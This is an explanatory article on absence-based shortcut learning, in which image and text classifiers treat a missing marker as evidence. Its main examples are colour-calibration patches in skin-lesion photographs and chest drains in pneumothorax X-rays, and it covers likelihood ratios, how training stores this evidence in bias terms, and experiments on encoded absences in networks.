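# Shortcut learning from missing features: when a model treats the absence of a marker as evidence

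## What it means to rely on something missing

Researchers train cancer classifiers on a public archive of skin photographs in which almost half of the pictures of benign lesions show a small coloured patch for calibrating colour. None of the pictures of malignant lesions do. A model trained on the archive can learn that a patch means "benign", but it can also learn that no patch means "malignant", which makes it more likely to classify a harmless mole as cancer when the photograph has no patch.

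Both rules are shortcuts. A model of this kind learns from pictures labelled with the right answer, and training adjusts it until its scores, one for each possible label, agree with those answers. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture should count. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution (the mix of examples the model learned from) but relies on something other than what the task is about. As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the positions no longer matched the shapes.

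A *marker* is a concrete thing that an input may contain or lack, such as a coloured patch, a chest drain or a hedging phrase. A *spurious cue* is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so when the model is used. A marker's presence and its absence can each be a spurious cue.

Researchers disagree somewhat on what makes a cue spurious. For Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a spurious cue is one whose link to the label is unstable and tends to change when real-world data shift. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) bases the distinction on the purpose of the task. The water behind a duck is irrelevant to someone sorting birds by anatomy but relevant to someone sorting them by habitat. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines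 this instability exactly by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. None of these definitions requires the marker to be present, so the absence of a patch can be a spurious cue just as its presence can.

### One correlation, two rules

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) gives counts for the skin archive that fill a two-by-two table of marker against label.

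| | Benign | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch present | 8,973 | 0 | 0% |
| Patch missing | 10,325 | 2,506 | 19.5% |
| All images | 19,298 | 2,506 | 11.5% |

The top row supports the rule "marker, therefore A", where A is benign. The row below it supports "no marker, therefore B", where B is malignant. The second rule is much weaker because four in five patch-free images are also benign, but the share of malignant lesions still rises from 11.5% to 19.5% when the patch is missing.

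That the two rules come together is a matter of arithmetic. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, define a spurious correlation as a label y and an attribute value a for which P(y | a) differs from P(y): knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Write m = 1 for "marker present" and m = 0 for "marker missing". Then

P(y) = P(m = 1) · P(y | m = 1) + P(m = 0) · P(y | m = 0).

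Any marker that is informative when present is also informative when missing, though perhaps only slightly. This is because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without the marker, so if one is above the average, the other must be below it. In the archive, 88.5% of all images are benign, compared with 100% of patched images and 80.5% of patch-free ones. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) built a version of the skin data in which a missing patch identifies the label as surely as a present one, because every benign training image has a patch and no malignant one does.

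A correlation in the data only makes a shortcut possible. Ravuru and Srivastava note that in one large collection of sentence pairs, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appears, but that this alone does not show whether a model trained on this data uses the word. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the collection, and BERT relied on several cues for "contradiction" that RoBERTa did not. To establish that a model uses a shortcut, researchers have to change the marker and check whether the model's predictions change.

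### A definition by intervention

A *presence-based shortcut* is reliance on a marker being there as evidence for a label. An *absence-based shortcut* is reliance on a marker not being there as evidence for a label. The second kind has a test in two halves. Let B be the label that goes with the missing marker. The model has an absence-based shortcut for B if

- adding the marker to an input that lacks it lowers the score for B, and
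- erasing the marker from an input that has it raises the score for B,

while the true content, here the lesion itself, stays fixed. Hesse and colleagues use the same sort of intervention one level down, on single units inside a network: a unit whose activation falls when a concept is added to the input has an *encoded absence* of that concept.

The condition about true content takes some work to meet. Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into 492 malignant test images and had to discard 131 because the patch covered part of the lesion, and a score that drops for that reason is not evidence of a shortcut. The second half of the test, erasing the marker, is needed because a patch might lower the malignant score merely by being unlike anything in the model's training data. Nauta and colleagues tentatively explain the behaviour of a classifier they had retrained on patch-free images this way.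 Erasing patches barely changed that classifier's output, so it fails the second half.

When a task has only two labels, their probabilities usually have to sum to one, so whatever lowers "malignant" raises "benign" by the same amount. Suppose one model adds two points to its raw benign score when a patch is present, and an otherwise identical model subtracts two points from its raw malignant score. Their predictions are the same, so editing pictures and comparing probabilities can't distinguish them. The definition therefore has to be applied to the raw score for each label, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The difference matters because an engineer who inspects only the benign score will find the patch's effect in the first model but not in the second. With three or more labels, the predictions also differ, because a bonus for "benign" lowers the probabilities of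 all the other labels in the same proportion, whereas a penalty on "melanoma" raises the probabilities of the others.

### Lost support and unnoticed gaps

Using absence as evidence is easy to confuse with merely losing a helpful cue. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that take both images and text could tell if an object was in a photograph. Llama-3.2, a 2024 model, recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in odd places such as a warehouse. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy across a standard collection of everyday photographs fell from 88.0% to 67.6% when the supporting cue was missing. (These figures use the cue with the largest gap for each object, so they show the worst cue rather than a typical one.) The natural explanation is that the street supported the answer "hydrant", and without it the model had to recognise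 the hydrant on its own. That is a presence-based shortcut failing because its cue is missing. It would be an absence-based shortcut only if the model also treated the missing street as evidence for some other answer.

When there are many labels, one can check whether a model treats the absence of a cue for A as evidence for B by following the score for B instead of the score for A. A cow on a beach may lose the support that grass gives to "cow" without any particular other label gaining. With a yes-or-no question, the two effects are harder to tell apart because a lower score for "yes" means a higher score for "no". Hosseini and colleagues compared photographs that happened to contain the cue with others that happened not to, which cannot settle whether the missing cue counted as evidence for "no" or only removed support for "yes".

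Failing to notice that something is missing is a different fault, and recent models often make this mistake. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40–70% of the edited photographs, while human annotators were right on 98% of them. On the unedited originals, the models were right 94–100% of the time.

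Text shows the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When a fact had been added or altered, the models scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the set-up. When a fact had been left out, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that models that could identify lines inserted into a poem almost perfectly did far worse at listing lines removed from it, even when given the original.

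Models whose output stays the same in these tests when something important is removed could still use an absence-based shortcut, in which removing something unimportant changes the output. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one of the open models, and it separated edited from original pictures better than the model's own immediate answers did (0.89–0.94 against 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They point out that the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing rather than the missing part. Even so, a model's answers about what is missing are a poor guide to what affects its output.

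### When the marker disappears, and when it spreads

Testing on held-out examples from the same source does not expose a shortcut, because the marker and the label go together there just as they did in training. The shortcut becomes a problem when the share of inputs with the marker falls or rises. Nauta and colleagues name both risks for the skin classifier: patches may no longer be available, or a patch may appear next to a malignant lesion because the photographer did not yet know the diagnosis.

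Hesse and colleagues measured the effect in their synthetic version of the data, on a model that had not been corrected for the bias. The last row below combines their results for patched benign and patched malignant images, which they tested in separate sets.

| Where the patch appears | Accuracy on benign images | Accuracy on malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign images only, as in training | 1.00 | 0.99 |
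| No images | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| All images | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the marker, here a patch in the image, disappears from every input, the model applies the rule "no marker, therefore malignant" to everybody, and nearly all patients with a harmless mole receive an alarm. If the marker spreads to every input, the model misses the cancers, because it had been using the marker's absence as evidence of malignancy.

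These figures come from a marker that matched the label perfectly, which is rare in real data. In the real archive, the match is only partial. There, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a standard model correctly classified 96.5% of benign images with patches and 55.9% of those without. The images with patches may also be easier to classify for other reasons.

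The first shift, in which the marker disappears, is more common because almost any photograph lacks a colour chart. The second requires someone to introduce the marker. Which shift causes the worse error depends on the label the marker accompanied. In the skin example, the marker accompanied benign images, so its disappearance leads to needless biopsies and its introduction leads to missed cancers. If it had accompanied malignant images instead, its disappearance would lead to missed cancers.

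### A literature written in terms of presence

Most research on shortcuts describes them in terms of features that are present. Geirhos and colleagues describe grass as a predictor of "cow". *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to train a classifier to ignore the coloured patches. It describes a network that learns to look for patches as a sign that a lesion is benign, but does not discuss how a missing patch might affect a prediction of "malignant". The survey of shortcuts and confounders gives a hypothetical dataset in which pictures of waterbirds have a photographer's signature and pictures of landbirds have none. It treats this as one spurious correlation and does not separate the rule that a signature means a waterbird from the rule that no signature means a landbird.

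*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts mistakes in which a feature's presence produces a wrong label, as when a ski mask and a view of the Alps yield "ski" with no skis in the picture. It explicitly excludes cases in which a feature's absence keeps the model from giving the right label. Even in those excluded cases, the model lacks support for the right label but does not use the absence itself as evidence.

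Researchers also build this habit into their methods. Ravuru and Srivastava keep only patterns that are more common under a given label, test whether the model over-predicts that label when the pattern is present, and then delete the pattern to see whether the label's probability falls. If the probability rises instead, they exclude the pattern, even though a model that treats the pattern's absence as evidence for the label would produce that rise. The method could still catch such a shortcut if the language model that proposes the patterns phrased one negatively ("contains no negation word"), but that model is instructed to propose patterns that appear in the text.

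Little work addresses absence explicitly, and what exists is recent. Heo and colleagues remark in passing that human annotations of the skin images mark the patch only where it is present, and so do not fully specify the spurious correlation. Hesse and colleagues, who treat the subject at length, knew of no earlier systematic study of how networks encode or exploit absent concepts, only scattered observations that defined absence in different ways. Estimating how common absence-based shortcuts are therefore requires returning to experiments designed around presence and examining the cases where the marker was absent.

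## How training turns a missing marker into evidence

The strength of a missing marker as evidence depends on how common the marker is under each label. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable an observation is under one label than under another. For a missing marker it is

P(no marker | B) / P(no marker | A).

In the skin archive, A is benign and B is malignant. Nauta and colleagues counted 10,325 benign images without a patch out of 19,298, so P(no patch | benign) is about 0.535. No malignant image has a patch, so P(no patch | malignant) is 1 and the ratio is 1 / 0.535, or about 1.87.

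Doctors do the same calculation with diagnostic test results. According to Unbound Medicine's *Odds-Likelihood Ratios*, the odds of disease after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. (Odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it.) Before anyone looks for a patch, the odds of malignancy in the archive are 2,506 to 19,298, or 0.130. A missing patch raises them to 0.243, which is the rise from 11.5% to 19.5% in the two-by-two table. The likelihood ratio for a present patch is zero, so within the archive a patch rules malignancy out. The patch works like a test for harmless moles that never labels a cancer harmless but misses more than half of the harmless moles, so a negative result means little.

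The absence of a marker becomes strong evidence for one label when nearly every example of the other label has it. The table below assumes that no malignant image has the marker and varies the share of benign images that do.

| Benign images with the marker | Likelihood ratio of absence | Chance of malignancy without the marker, if 11.5% of all images are malignant | The same, if half of all images are malignant |
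|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 12.6% | 52.6% |
| 46.5% (the archive) | 1.87 | 19.5% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 39.4% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 20 | 72.2% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 92.8% | 99.0% |

The ratio depends on the few benign images that lack the marker. Someone looking through the images would hardly notice whether 95% or 99% of the benign ones had the marker, but that increase cuts the share without it from 5% to 1%, which makes a missing marker five times as informative.

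Presence and absence are equally strong evidence when the marker is as rare under B as its absence is under A. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses such a dataset. (The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, is a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn.) A small patch sits in the corner of 95% of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of those from 5 to 9. Seeing the patch multiplies the odds of a low digit by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and not seeing it also multiplies the odds of a high digit by 19.

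Multiplying such a ratio by the evidence from the lesion is correct only if, among images with the same label, patches are unrelated to how the lesion looks. This is probably not true of the skin archive. After Nauta and colleagues erased the patches from benign test images, their classifier still recognised 78.8% of those images as benign, compared with only 53.7% of the benign images that never had a patch. Erasing random areas of the patch-free images raised their figure only to 55.9%, so traces of the erasing explain little of this gap. Patches therefore seem to be more common in images of moles that are easier to classify. Among harder moles, a smaller share of benign images would have a patch, so the likelihood ratio of a missing patch would be closer to 1.

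### Two shortcuts, one function

Not every classifier uses this ratio. Stanford NLP, a language research group, contrasts two versions of naive Bayes, a simple text classifier that combines the evidence from individual words. The Bernoulli version includes the probability of each missing word, while missing words have no effect on the decision in the multinomial version.

Logistic regression, the simplest relative of a neural network, has no separate term for a missing marker but can still learn from one. Let x be 1 when the marker is present and 0 when it is missing. The model computes a score

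f = b + wx

and converts it into a probability of B, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). The weight w belongs to the marker. The *bias* b is a constant that the model adds for every input, and the word has nothing to do with biased data here. The score is b without the marker and b + w with it.

Now record the opposite fact, with x′ = 1 − x, so that x′ is 1 when the marker is missing. Substitution gives

f = b + w(1 − x′) = (b + w) − wx′,

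which is another logistic regression, with bias b + w and weight −w. Take the patched digits, with high digits as B, both classes equally common and the shapes of the digits left out of account. In the first notation, b is ln 19 = 2.94 and w is −5.89, so the patch counts against B. In the second, the bias is −2.94 and the weight is +5.89, so the missing patch counts for B. Every image gets the same score either way. For a model with two labels and a single score, the presence-based and the absence-based shortcut are one function under two descriptions.

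### Why the evidence ends up in the bias

Training does not treat the two notations alike. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, compares the predicted probability p of B with the true label y (1 for B, 0 for A) and changes the parameters in small steps of size η:

change in b = −η(p − y)

change in w = −η(p − y)x

When the marker is missing from an image, x is 0, so training on that image changes b but not w.

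Suppose that a balanced version of the skin archive has equal numbers of malignant and benign images, that 46.5% of the benign ones have a patch, and that b and w start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every image. On the first pass through the data, the errors on benign and malignant images cancel out and b does not move. Only benign images have x = 1, so w falls. The model now treats a patch as evidence for "benign" but does not yet treat a missing patch as evidence. The lower scores then shrink the errors on the patched benign images, so the errors no longer cancel and b starts to rise. If the patch is the model's only input, b settles at ln 1.87 = 0.63, which is exactly the evidence that a missing patch provides. The model first learns about whichever state is coded as 1, so if x = 1 meant a missing patch, it would learn that a missing patch suggests malignancy before learning that a present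 one suggests the opposite.

In the real archive, b must also reflect the rarity of malignancy. Its final value is ln 0.130 + ln 1.87 = −2.04 + 0.63 = −1.42, and an engineer can't tell from that number alone how much comes from the base rate and how much from the missing patch. Inspecting w shows that a patch counts towards "benign", but there is no term for its absence. Deleting the bias would remove the absence-based evidence, because f = wx is zero for every patch-free image and the model would give all of them a probability of one half.

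Psychologists have debated the same asymmetry in people and animals. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a formula for animal learning that the engineers Widrow and Hoff developed independently. It strengthens or weakens the link between a cue and an outcome in proportion to the prediction error, but only for cues that are present. Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed in 1994 that people also adjust the links of absent cues. Nixon, Poelstra and van Rij (2022), in *Does error-driven learning occur in the absence of cues?*, simulated both versions, with a background cue on every trial that has the same role as b. The 1994 version predicts that a cue that disappears after an early block of trials will gradually become evidence against the outcome. In an experiment with 60 people, ratings of such cues did not change significantly by the final test. This favours the original rule, but only partly, because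 these cues scored significantly higher than a brand-new cue only in some cases. Nixon and colleagues suggest that people who do draw conclusions from a missing cue use explicit reasoning.

The choice of notation also affects larger models. Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott (2013), in *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines*, studied networks that learn which patterns of zeros and ones are probable. If such a network can model a set of handwritten digits, it can also model a version with every bit flipped equally well, using different parameters. But ordinary training models the original digits better than the flipped ones. Centring fixes this by subtracting an offset, such as the average value μ, from each variable. A present marker then enters as 1 − μ and a missing one as −μ, so both states change the weight, and flipping the data no longer affects training. Melchior and colleagues count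 batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, as a related technique. The asymmetry is therefore probably milder in modern networks than in the equations above, though this is an inference from their result.

### Why three or more labels differ

With several labels, the model computes a score s = b + wx for each one and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each label has its own b and w. Recoding x still leaves the function unchanged, but "the marker supports A" and "its absence supports B" are no longer equivalent. The table shows two imaginary datasets with three equally common labels.

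| Share of A, B and C with the marker | Probabilities of A, B and C when the marker is present | Probabilities of A, B and C when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5%, 5% | 90.5%, 4.8%, 4.8% | 2.6%, 48.7%, 48.7% |
| 95%, 5%, 95% | 48.7%, 2.6%, 48.7% | 4.8%, 90.5%, 4.8% |

In the top row, the marker indicates A, and its absence rules A out without favouring B over C. In the bottom row, every label but B usually comes with the marker, so when the marker is absent, the label is B with 90.5% probability. The marker's presence doesn't distinguish A from C. A model trained on such data would have a shortcut for B based on the marker's absence, but no equally specific shortcut based on its presence. Someone who looked only for markers that indicate a label would miss this shortcut.

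### How a network encodes an absence

Logistic regression receives the marker as a ready-made input, but an image network has to build its own detectors from pixels. In symbols, the condition that Hesse and colleagues set for a unit z to encode the absence of a concept is

z(input with the concept) < z(same input without it).

The comparison applies to one input at a time, so a unit may encode an absence in some pictures and not in others.

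Their proof that networks can do this is a construction with two parts. Let d be the activation of a detector in the preceding layer, which is positive when the concept is present and zero otherwise. The unit computes

z = c − ad,

where −a is a negative weight from the detector and c is a source of positive activation. Without the concept, z equals c, and with it, z falls. The positive source is necessary because many networks set negative activations to zero before passing them on. If c were zero, the unit would output zero whether the concept was there or not.

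The source c can be the bias, which makes the unit closely resemble the logistic regression above. It can also be an average over the preceding layer or the activation of a second concept. With a second concept, the unit responds to "setter features and no spaniel features" rather than to missing spaniel features alone. A bias works for any input, but the other sources may fail on inputs that contain little. Hesse and colleagues expect this difference to matter more for sparse tables of data than for photographs. In networks that rescale activations relative to one another, the detector can also lower this unit without a negative weight by raising all the other units, because the rescaling then reduces this one.

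In a toy model, training produced the construction by itself. Hesse and colleagues generated 20,000 small images with 8 to 12 coloured pixels, none of them green, and added a single green pixel to half of them. They trained a two-layer network to separate images with a green pixel (class 1) from images without one (class 2). After training, one unit in the first layer responded to green and the other to red and blue. The output for class 2 had a positive weight from the red-and-blue unit and a negative weight from the green unit. This output averaged 0.22 on class 2 images, but the average fell to −0.11 when the researchers added a green pixel.

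This network had no bias terms, so the red and blue pixels, which appear in every image and carry no information about the class, supplied the positive activation instead. The output for class 1 had the same pattern of weights in reverse, so it encoded the absence of the uninformative red pixels. Hesse and colleagues trained the network five times and reported the best run, because a network this small did not always converge. The example therefore shows that training can produce an encoded absence, but not that it usually does.

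### Absence in networks trained on real photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers encode absences. They used two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They examined each channel in the last layer before classification. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

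For every channel, the researchers collected the 100 photographs that activated it most. They also searched the photographs for the eight 48-by-48-pixel patches that activated the channel least. They then pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs and measured the channel's activation again. Since any pasted square makes a photograph look unnatural, they repeated the procedure with random patches and with the patches that activated the channel most.

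| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating patch | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the activation by 0.30 and a least activating patch lowered it by 2.04, so most of the fall came from what the patch showed rather than from the pasting. ResNet-50 behaved similarly. The fall was smaller in ViT-B/16, but its figures are not comparable with the others because the researchers recorded the lowest activation in the picture instead of the average. Patch size mattered a good deal. In VGG19, least activating patches of 32 pixels lowered the average only to 2.14, while patches of 64 pixels lowered it below zero. In ResNet-50, least activating patches also had a strong effect in the first block of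 layers but a much weaker one in the middle blocks.

Compared with random patches, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Because the search picked the most extreme patches from a large set of photographs, these counts show that nearly every channel has something that suppresses it, but not that missing features often decide a classification.

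A further experiment tested whether suppressing a channel changes ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, Hesse and colleagues took the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The predicted class changed in 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of this effect may come from features the patches add, since a piece of another dog can raise the score for that dog's breed. When the researchers ruled this out by preventing any unit's activation from rising above its original level, the rates were 8.2% for the chosen patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone therefore had a real but modest effect. The experiment may underestimate the total effect of suppression, because the patches targeted only one channel per photograph.

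Many of these absences are legitimate evidence. Hesse and colleagues found channels that responded to features of one class and encoded the absence of features of closely related classes. For example, the activation of a channel that was important for recognising Border Collies fell in response to parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. This finding comes from selected examples, but the strategy makes sense because checking that the features of the wrong breed are missing helps to tell two similar breeds apart. A skin classifier that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer uses the same mechanism, but there it is a shortcut because the patch has no bearing on the lesion.

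### Is absence harder to learn than presence?

Whether a network uses a cue depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label in training, from *availability*, how easily the model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features, one that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and one that did so less often. They made the less predictive feature more available by increasing its magnitude, and compared the trained networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

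When the less predictive feature had a large enough advantage in magnitude, the networks relied on it more than on the other feature. In one setting, a feature had a predictivity of 85% and 64 times the magnitude of the other. The networks relied on it more than its predictivity justified, and deeper networks relied on it more. Size in the image had a similar effect. When the features were the colours of a circle and a square, ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even if that colour was less predictive.

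Hermann and colleagues found that linear models showed almost none of this preference, but that adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. Their proof assumes that examples vary little within each group, which Lim and colleagues consider a risky assumption for real data. Lim and colleagues' analysis allows more realistic variation and finds that even linear networks favour the feature that most examples share. They also found that the patch in the digits dataset became more available as they enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven pixels.

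Neither experiment compares a marker's presence with its absence, so the claims below about absence are inferences. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, both shapes appear in every image, and in the patched digits the two cues are linked.

By Lim and colleagues' measure, the two should be equally available when there are two labels. The measure is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where g lists the label that the cue suggests for each image, +1 or −1, and K records how strongly training on one image changes the output for another. Exchanging "patch" for "no patch" turns g into −g, and the two minus signs cancel.

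A large, conspicuous marker should make it easier for a network to learn to use either the marker's presence or its absence as evidence. A patch occupies pixels that a detector can respond to, whereas a missing patch leaves only ordinary skin, so the network has to check everywhere the patch might have been. A network that already has a patch detector can turn the lack of a detection into evidence with one negative weight or a shift in the bias. The absence-based shortcut should therefore depend on the same detector as the presence-based one.

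Learning from a missing marker may still take longer than learning from a present one. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a work on what researchers have learned from pigeons, reports that the birds learn faster when a distinctive feature marks the rewarded pictures than when it marks the unrewarded ones. A model that learns from prediction errors reproduces this difference. It can learn to hold back a response only after it has begun to respond, and when the rewarded pictures share no feature, it must first learn to respond to each background separately. Similarly, in the construction for encoded absence, a negative weight has no effect until something else activates the unit. Networks trained by gradient descent might show the same delay, but a delay need not leave the rule weaker, since the uncorrected model trained on the synthetic skin data still ended up calling almost every patch-free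 mole malignant.

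## Medical images: chest drains and coloured patches

The coloured patch accompanies harmless moles, so its absence points towards disease. The best-studied marker in chest X-rays is the chest drain, whose absence points towards health instead. Doctors often use a drain to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air escapes from the lung and gets trapped between it and the wall of the chest. The drain is a plastic tube that lets the air out, and it is easy to see on later X-rays. Patients with a drain have therefore usually been diagnosed already. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually benign, so patients without a drain most need a classifier's help.

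Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) report drain counts from a Munich hospital in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*. Of 1,476 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 73.3% showed a drain, compared with 13.1% of the 4,782 X-rays without a pneumothorax. Seeing a drain therefore multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by about 5.6 (0.733 / 0.131), and not seeing one multiplies the odds of a lung without a pneumothorax by about 3.3 (0.869 / 0.267). A missing drain is thus stronger evidence than a missing patch, whose likelihood ratio in the skin archive is 1.87. A classifier trained on X-rays like these can improve its training scores by treating a drain as evidence of a pneumothorax and a missing drain as evidence against one.

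### How a radiologist found the gap

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known public classifier for chest X-rays. The model was trained on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in images without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax images showed one.

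The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and only 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. This second difference is partly because fewer of the pneumothoraces had no drain, so there were fewer correct alarms for the same number of false ones.

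Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm could have found the problem. They took the model's internal activity for each pneumothorax image, grouped images with similar activity into clusters, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. The algorithm didn't identify the drain as the difference, so a person would still have had to notice what most of the high-error images lacked. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure failed to separate out images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

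In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found the same gap on other data. They trained classifiers on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and measured an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On images from ChestX-ray14, the same classifiers reached 0.81 and 0.66. None of the negative test images had a drain, so a classifier that relied only on drains would have scored perfectly when the positive images had them.

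### Three explanations

The model may treat a missing drain as evidence that there is no pneumothorax, which would be an absence-based shortcut. Or it may only lack a cue that helps it in other images, and have to rely on the lung alone. Or the pneumothorax may be harder to see in cases without drains, perhaps because doctors are less likely to drain a small one.

Researchers could test the last explanation by editing the images. If they erase the drain from an image with a pneumothorax and the score falls, subtler disease cannot be the reason, because the lung is unchanged. Adding a drain to an image without a pneumothorax would show whether the drain alone raises the score.

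The other two explanations are harder to separate because this kind of classifier has only one score, for pneumothorax, and both would lower it. The score should fall to the level the lung alone would produce if the model has only lost a cue, and below that level if the model counts the missing drain as evidence against pneumothorax.

### Whether cases without drains are subtler

Subtle disease can lower an AUC. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, excluded all images with drains from their data. One of their two systems still had a lower AUC for small pneumothoraces (0.886) than for large ones (0.997). If the untreated cases in ChestX-ray14 were mostly small, their size could account for much of the gap.

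In Munich, the share of pneumothorax cases without a drain varied little with size. It was 27.6% when the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm, 23.9% at 1–2 cm and 28.4% above 2 cm. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether CheXNet could distinguish pneumothoraces without drains from drained patients who had no pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.59, 0.48 and 0.55 for the three sizes, so it did little better than chance even on the largest untreated cases. When only the positive images showed drains, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88.

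Radiology residents could detect pneumothorax without the drain. On emergency X-rays that contained no tubes, the combined judgement of three residents reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.719 for CheXNet. The comparison with drained patients has a weakness, because some of those labelled "negative" may have had a remaining pneumothorax that the X-ray didn't show. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) note this problem in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, which used images from the same hospital.

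If cases without drains were simply harder, every model should do worse on them. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) compared several models on the same test images.

| Model | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| tCheXNet, a later variant | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| Graf and colleagues, cropped to the lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 |
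| Graf and colleagues, only the top and base of each lung | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Graf and colleagues, trained to outline the pneumothorax | 0.919 | 0.927 |

Two of the five did as well without drains as with them. Only 39 of the positive images lacked a drain, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but they suggest that the gap depends more on the model than on the patients. Rueckel and colleagues' results on the Munich images also support this. When only some of the positive training images had outlines of the pneumothorax, the AUC rose from 0.60 without drains to 0.77 with them. When all of them had outlines, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.89. The second model also had different training images, so the outlines may not fully explain the difference between the two models.

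### Edited X-rays

*RadEdit* (2023) describes a way to stress-test medical classifiers by editing images. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, redraws the part of an X-ray covered by one mask, while a second mask protects another part. In one experiment, the researchers erased the pneumothorax and protected the drain. They needed edited images because only 16 real images in their test set showed a drain without a pneumothorax.

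A classifier trained on the biased collection correctly classified 93.3% of ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the 628 edited ones. It classified the other edited images as showing a pneumothorax, although the editing had removed it. A second classifier, also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains, was correct on 93.7% of the ordinary images and 81.7% of the edited ones, so flaws in the editing explain little of the first classifier's drop in accuracy.

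This experiment shows that a drain can be enough for a positive prediction. Because every edited image kept its drain, the experiment doesn't show how the classifier handles a pneumothorax without a drain. To test that, the researchers would have to erase the drain and leave the pneumothorax.

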